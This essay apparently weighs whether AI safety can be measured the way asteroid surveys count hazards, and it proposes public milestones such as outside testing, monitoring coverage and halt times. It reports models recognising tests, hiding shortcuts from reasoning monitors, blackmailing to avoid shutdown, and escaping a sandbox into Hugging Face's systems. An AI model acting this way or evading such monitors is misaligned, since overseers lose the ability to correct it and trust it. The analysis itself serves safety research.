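Developers replace their best models within months. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reported results in September for twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November, the robot-control benchmark *SayDo* (2026) had results for Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had published safety results for Gemini 4 Argon. Findings about an old model may suggest what to look for in its successor, but researchers still have to repeat the tests on the new model.

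Test results can also be incomplete for a model that stays in use. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its step-by-step reasoning. This matters because safety researchers read that reasoning for signs of trouble. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

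An asteroid endangers people only by hitting Earth, so one calculation of its orbit can show whether it is a threat. An AI model, however, can fail in ways that nobody has thought to test. In 2025, researchers reported experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Finding four more asteroids would have brought a survey closer to a known total, but there is no known total for the ways a model can fail.

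Estimating how many AI failures remain undiscovered would be very hard. Harris's method for asteroids relies on re-detections, so astronomers have to recognize when they have seen the same object twice. If one researcher sees a model hide a bug and another sees it switch off a failing test, they may have found one kind of failure or two. No physical fact determines which, and the estimated total depends on the answer. A developer can fix every failure on a fixed list of tests, but no one knows how that list relates to all possible failures.

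### Models that react to measurement

Li and colleagues tested whether models can tell when someone is testing them. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

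Li and colleagues had to tailor their test to each model, choosing up to five questions from a pool of 20, because questions that revealed this ability well in one model could do little better than chance in another. In a separate experiment, they found that about 11 percent of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the transcript. Astronomers also have to correct for their instruments, but they can use the same telescope and the same corrections on thousands of asteroids.

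Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested. In *SayDo*, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the episodes that look most like tests may differ in other ways. *SayDo* does not attribute any systematic effect to awareness. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

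*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. But the paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognize the test. Even if the average effect is small, it is a problem if nobody knows how large the effect is for the model being evaluated. Astronomers can simulate which asteroids their surveys miss because those asteroids follow the same laws of motion as the ones they find. To do the same, evaluators would have to know how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Researchers have found this out in one special case, by adjusting the internal activations of a model that they had trained to behave differently in tests, but outsiders seldom have that kind of access to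 commercial models.

A measurement can also go wrong because developers train a model against it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run with a penalty for shortcuts, meaning solutions that earn a good score without properly doing the task. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the details from Google's safety report, which says the run was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the terms stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

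Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, from 100 to 126. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who measured progress by searching the reasoning for these terms would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse. The asteroid counts had errors, but a telescope survey cannot make the remaining asteroids darker and therefore harder to find.

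### From a count to an amount of harm

The best-known argument against comparing the two risks comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that researchers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, which show how frequency falls as energy rises. Researchers can also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this works only because an impact is a "purely physical system". The main unknowns about AI are future technology and how people will govern it, and no past event is similar enough to use as a guide.

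The asteroid estimates are less firm than they can sound. The 2003 and 2017 risk studies relied on a guess about how many people a global catastrophe would kill, and the 2003 study's highest estimate of the remaining casualties was 14 times its lowest. But the AI estimates are much further apart. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the experienced forecasters put it at least 100 times lower.

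Asteroids can also be ranked by size, so a size limit picks out the worst ones even when the number of deaths is uncertain. The harm from an AI model depends on who uses it, what they ask it to do and what it is connected to. For example, a model that deletes files without permission does no damage in a test folder but a great deal in a hospital's records.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a further problem. Researchers can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody acted, then calculate how much of it a survey removes. AI has no such baseline, because the people who build it also try to make it controllable as part of making a useful product. Without a baseline, nobody can calculate retired risk, the quantity the 2003 team used to choose its target.

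*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities can still help policymakers and let people check who predicts AI progress well. That is a reasonable defence of forecasting, but a forecast of extinction gives no population to count. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasts of narrower milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, are useful.

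Russell uses the comparison for a different purpose, to argue that work on AI should start early because preparation can take a long time. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an excerpt from his 2019 book, he asks whether people would wait until 2068 to act if an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069. But his example assumes that astronomers have already found and tracked the asteroid.

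In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Chevalier (2025) compares AI risk with asteroid risk to see how much governments will pay to reduce them. Both could cause anything from a local disaster to extinction, and a country that reduces either one also protects every other country, so the others can leave it to pay. She says asteroids differ because astronomers assess them one by one as they find them, and because the technology for removing the danger is increasingly well defined.

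Chevalier puts the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States or a substantial part of it at 2.4 in a million a year, and guesses that NASA's work has halved it. Over ten years, that saves an expected 4,100 of 340 million lives. At a cost of $3 billion, this comes to about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of her $7.5 million benchmark. Her cost per life is too low because she counts the whole population as killed even in a city-sized impact. Leaving those impacts out raises it to about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark. Chevalier suspects that the public finds small probabilities hard to judge, and that AI risk will be harder still because its probabilities are subjective. If she is right, a good count makes it easier to judge whether spending is adequate but does not ensure adequate spending.

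### What can be listed

In principle, someone could list all of certain AI-related things on a given date. Few companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable models. Li and colleagues covered the closed frontier models they focused on with six models from three companies. Large training runs, the long computing jobs that produce such models, need so many chips that few organizations can afford them. Large data centres are buildings that use a lot of power. A complete list of any of these would be useful, but it would not measure risk directly.

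| Population | What a complete list would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Whom to inspect or regulate | How carefully each one works |
| Released frontier models | What the public can use, and which models lack safety tests | Models that developers use only internally |
| Large training runs | Where more capable models may soon appear | Whether the resulting model is safe |
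| Large data centres | Who has the capacity to train or run such models | What the computers are doing |

Counting these populations would answer part of the objection. Regulators can find out whether every released frontier model has had a particular test without knowing every way a model can fail. They could report, for example, that 18 of 20 had been tested, and outsiders could check the number. But that number would be a poor measure of risk if the test is poor, or if the two untested models are the dangerous ones.

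Someone also has to decide which training runs count as large. The obvious measure is the computation a run uses, which would stand in for capability as H does for an asteroid's size. But the conversion from H to diameter changes only when astronomers improve their estimates of albedo, whereas developers keep getting more capability from the same computation. A fixed threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models over time, and a moving one would make it hard to compare counts from year to year. Small runs matter too. The run in which Google saw silent shortcuts increase would not be on a list of released models, and probably not on a list of large runs either.

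Owners may also deliberately hide what inspectors are trying to count, and the method astronomers use to estimate how many objects they have missed would leave out anything hidden from every search. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres, 20 of them hidden in this way. One search finds 40 of the other 80. A second, independent search also finds 40, of which 20 were already on the first list. Since the first search found half of the centres in the second, the method treats those first 40 as half of the total and gives an estimate of 80. Inspectors would know of 60 centres and report 75 percent completeness, when the true figure is 60 percent.

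Governments have one advantage over astronomers, because they can make developers report a model or training run before training starts. If developers report honestly, the list could be complete from the first day, without any search.

It would not stay complete by itself. Suppose that models stay in use for an average time L, that new ones replace them at the same rate, and that each takes an average time T to be tested. If both happen at random, the share of current models that have been tested settles at

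C = L / (L + T)

Near-Earth asteroids last at least a million years (L), and surveys took about six years on average to find a given kilometre-sized one (T), so the share found (C) can come very close to 100 percent. If frontier models stay in use for a year and testing takes six months, the share of current models that have been tested is 67 percent, however long the programme runs. Keeping it at 90 percent would mean testing each new model within about 40 days on average.

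If a programme had tested 90 percent of AI models and then lost its funding, the tested share would fall to about 33 percent within a year as new models replaced the old ones. By contrast, a year without asteroid searches would barely affect the catalogue of large asteroids.

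## Measurable milestones for AI safety, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have set themselves safety goals with deadlines, even though nobody can list every way a model might fail. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set the most ambitious one. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To check its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the methods caught them.

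The goal had a date but no numerical measure of progress or success. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing machine learning and safety researchers that it was solved, but it did not name anyone to make that judgement.

OpenAI's computing pledge was easier to check. The company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the work. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, it would be only 2 percent of the total. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team never got what OpenAI had promised. Outsiders had to rely on such sources because OpenAI had no duty to report what the team received.

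OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, as The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* reported. The company kept working on alignment, but in November 2026, less than eight months before the original deadline, it wrote that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm from models in training.

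### The interpretability goal for 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that his company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would take 5 to 10 years, which would mean 2030 to 2035. Because the two descriptions are so similar, the 2027 goal was probably a stretch target. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* uses the longer estimate.

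Checking whether a method detects "most" problems requires knowing how many there are. According to Amodei's essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would make the catalogue at most 3 percent complete. This percentage is calculated like an asteroid survey's completeness figure, but the total number of features is a guess, and a list of concepts does not show which of them could lead to harm.

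The other way is to plant the problems. In an Anthropic experiment, one team gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. If researchers planted 20 flaws and the tools found 11, the tools would have found "most" of a known total. They might still miss most of the flaws that arise by accident, which may be harder to find.

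By December 2026 the goal looked unlikely to be met on time. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. This may bring the 2027 goal closer than the old programme would have. But Lindsey also described a growing need to improve and evaluate tools for monitoring a model's internal activity, which suggests that these tools do not yet detect most problems reliably. Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

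### A goal that Anthropic met

Anthropic had more success with a smaller goal. It pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, ways of getting a model past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared an automated system with bounty programmes it ran between April and September, and met the goal on 6 October.

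This goal had a comparison group and a stated test, and Anthropic could reach it without a scientific breakthrough. However, Anthropic ran both sides of the comparison and judged the result itself. It could also have made the goal easier by offering smaller rewards, which would have attracted weaker competition. The longer-term aim was to stay ahead of government-backed attackers, and no bounty programme can show how skilled those attackers are.

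### Outside tests before release

The share of frontier models that outsiders test before release would be easy to explain to the public. Companies announce their releases, so anyone can list the models, and developers often name the testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, includes alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute also tested how well people can monitor the model.

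Counting only released models leaves out some of the most dangerous situations. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), the model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI did not plan to release it. Outside tests of every model released that year would not have covered it.

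A developer could also raise the share by inviting outsiders to run short, easy tests. To prevent this, whoever keeps the count would have to set minimum requirements for the testers' time, their access, and the range of dangers they look for.

### Training and agents under monitoring

Developers use automated monitors to look for signs that a model is misbehaving. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which simple detectors pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated reviewers and then to people.

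In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also covers evaluations with tools. Because the rule defines which training and evaluations count, the percentage monitored would be a meaningful measure. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

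METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already estimated a similar share for OpenAI's internal agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. By its estimate, 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from agents at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). By November OpenAI reported that it monitored all internal use of frontier models with tools. If an outside count confirmed this, the company would have met the milestone within months, and the percentage could not rise any further.

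Monitoring can also become less effective while coverage stays at 100 percent, because monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that better base models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. Pachocki and his OpenAI colleagues consider their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. Lindsey reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is already less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

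The share of bad actions that a system catches is roughly its coverage multiplied by its detection rate. A company that monitors 80 percent of its agents' work and detects 90 percent of the bad actions in that work catches about 72 percent of all bad actions. If coverage rises to 100 percent but detection falls to 60 percent, the company catches only 60 percent. A better milestone would combine coverage with the monitors' success on planted bad actions. OpenAI already tests its monitors on simulated attacks, and an outsider could choose the attacks and keep them secret.

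### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Airlines and nuclear plants use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes models harder to predict.

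Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Each move is easy to identify, so a company could report the share of moves that had a reviewed safety case. But OpenAI's reviewers are mostly its own. An internal advisory group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company adds outside testing for its most capable models before public release.

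Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered the right threats. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's work as relatively lightweight. METR staff used only the text of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. A simple count of reviewed cases would give this review the same weight as one by a team with full access and the right to publish whatever it found. METR expects different terms in future.

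If a company must write a safety case for every deployment, it has a reason to make them weak and choose sympathetic reviewers. The milestone would mean more if reviewers published how many cases they rejected.

### Halt times

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. The system connects to every research job that runs a model, and output also stops if the system fails. Halt time is measured in seconds, and an outsider could test it by ordering unannounced stops.

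The 35-second figure covers only the last step. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. A company could improve its score by speeding up the last step while its staff still took hours to decide. It would be more useful to measure the time from the first bad action to the halt.

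### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitors or filters. In 2024 the research organization RAND proposed five security levels, defined by which attackers a developer could keep out. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop the most determined attacks by the most capable governments.

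These levels would suit a public milestone in some ways, because there are few frontier developers and an inspector could assess each one. Security also reduces the risk from theft, whatever the thief wants the model for. But it does not reduce the risk from a developer that misuses or fails to control its own model, and it is irrelevant to models whose weights the developer publishes.

Inspectors would have to keep the details confidential, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves. The public would see only the level and would have to trust the inspector. A level can also lapse, because attackers improve and AI models are getting better at breaking into computers. The goal would have to include holding a level under repeated attack tests, not just reaching it once.

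### Scores on safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. Benchmarks are the easiest milestones to adopt because they cost little to run and produce a percentage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes fixed tests alongside monitoring and audits by people who look for misbehaviour. One concern it raises is that fixed-test results may not carry over to real use, since models may recognize a test.

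Critics also argue that many safety scores mostly reflect general capability. For example, the Astra safety report includes HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions. A model that knows more medicine will probably score higher on it, even if the model is no more honest and no easier to control.

Suppose that, across many models, the correlation between a safety score and a measure of general capability is 0.9. Capability then accounts for 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variation in the safety score. One remedy is to compare each model with others of similar capability. If a company's score rises from 70 to 80 but models as capable as its new one average 82, the new model is two points below the average for its capability, despite the company's ten-point gain.

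An improvement can be valuable despite a correlation, since patients benefit from better medical answers whatever the cause. But if ordinary progress will raise a score anyway, a funder who pays for safety work to raise it may get nothing extra.

### Comparing the candidates

The table treats safety cases and halt times separately because they fail in different ways.

| Milestone | Is the population stated? | Who outside keeps the count? | Bearing on risk | How to game it | Who pays? | Next goal |
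|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested by outsiders before release | Yes for public releases, but it omits internal models | No official body | Moderate, depending on the tests | Allow only short or easy tests | Governments, donors and developers | Test internal models too |
| Training and agents under monitoring | Yes, in OpenAI's August rule | METR made one estimate for OpenAI's agents | High if the monitors work | Narrow the definition of what counts | Developers, at about 20% extra computing | A detection rate on planted attacks |
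| Deployments with a reviewed safety case | Only if companies define the stages | No official body; METR reviewed part of one report | Depends on the argument | Write weak cases, pick friendly reviewers | Developers and reviewers | Reviewers who can delay a deployment |
| Tested halt times | Yes, OpenAI's research jobs | Nobody; OpenAI reports its own | Limits damage after detection | Time only the last step | Developers | Time from bad action to halt |
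| Security level of weights | Yes, if it covers named developers | No official register | High for theft, none for other risks | Prepare only for the inspection | Developers, perhaps with public help | Hold the level against stronger attackers |
| Safety benchmark scores | Yes for the tasks, no for possible failures | Academics and other testers | Weak if scores follow capability | Train on similar tasks | Developers and research funders | A harder benchmark |

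Monitoring has the strongest direct link to preventing harm, if the count includes how often the monitors succeed. Benchmark scores are the weakest long-term target, although researchers still need them to find problems in particular models.

### What would suit a public funder

A government that funds AI safety for decades needs a goal that will still make sense when today's models are gone. Slower AI progress would make such a goal much easier to meet. If models stay in use for a year, a programme that wants to keep 90 percent of them tested has only about 40 days to test each one. If progress slowed and models lasted five years, it would have five times as long, or almost seven months. With 20 models in use, it would also need to test only four new ones a year instead of 20, and could use the time saved to retest old models with better methods.

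Outside testing is probably the best fit for a public funder. A public institute can do the testing itself, and the count of tested models is more credible if the developers do not keep it. The goal could be to test at least 90 percent of frontier models to a set depth, including models that only the developer's staff use. Weight security would be a good second goal, because a government can help developers defend against foreign spies and already employs people who know how those spies work. Monitoring and fast halts are part of a company's daily operations, so the company should cover their running costs and a public funder should pay for outside checks on them.

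Government institutes could take this on, but they began with modest budgets. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests models and funds research. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, and NASA's planetary defence programme received almost 30 times as much that year. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its mandate is to develop voluntary standards and test models for national security risks, but it does not specify what percentage of models to test.

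The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, to which OpenAI gave $7.5 million. OpenAI said the grant helped make the project one of the largest funds of its kind. An outside charity helps administer the grant, and the money is for research, not for testing OpenAI's models. Even so, an institute that publishes a count of the models it has tested should not depend on money from the companies that make them.

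Legislators could help by requiring developers to report the models they have in use. Companies must already follow some transparency rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European Union code of practice. A public institute could add up such reports only if companies used the same definitions of a model, a test and a release.

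### The case for open-ended research

A milestone also has a drawback, because it commits a funder to today's idea of what matters. Suppose that in 2025 a government had offered to pay Anthropic for every model feature it catalogued, with the goal of finding 90 percent of them. The count would have been easy to report, but the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both since moved away from trying to map models completely. The contract would have given Anthropic a reason to keep cataloguing features after its own researchers had found more urgent work.

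OpenAI expected this kind of change when it started its 2023 team, writing that its priorities would evolve substantially. In 2025 Amodei opposed laws that would make companies examine their models with interpretability tools, because it was not yet clear what such a law should require. He also pointed out that academics can do much of the research without huge computing resources. Steady grants would suit them better than a large project with a completion date, since a new method may take years to prove useful and may turn out to solve a different problem.

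Open-ended goals make it hard to tell whether funding is producing results. For example, a heading in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", describes an end state without a date. Almost any useful result could count as progress toward it, as with the war on cancer. A funder can limit this problem by having outside experts review the research every few years and requiring grant holders to publish failures as well as successes.

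A public programme could therefore measure testing by a count, where the task is clear enough to repeat, and judge research by its quality. It should keep the two budgets separate. Otherwise, whenever a burst of new models lowered the share tested, the institute would be tempted to move money out of research to raise it again.
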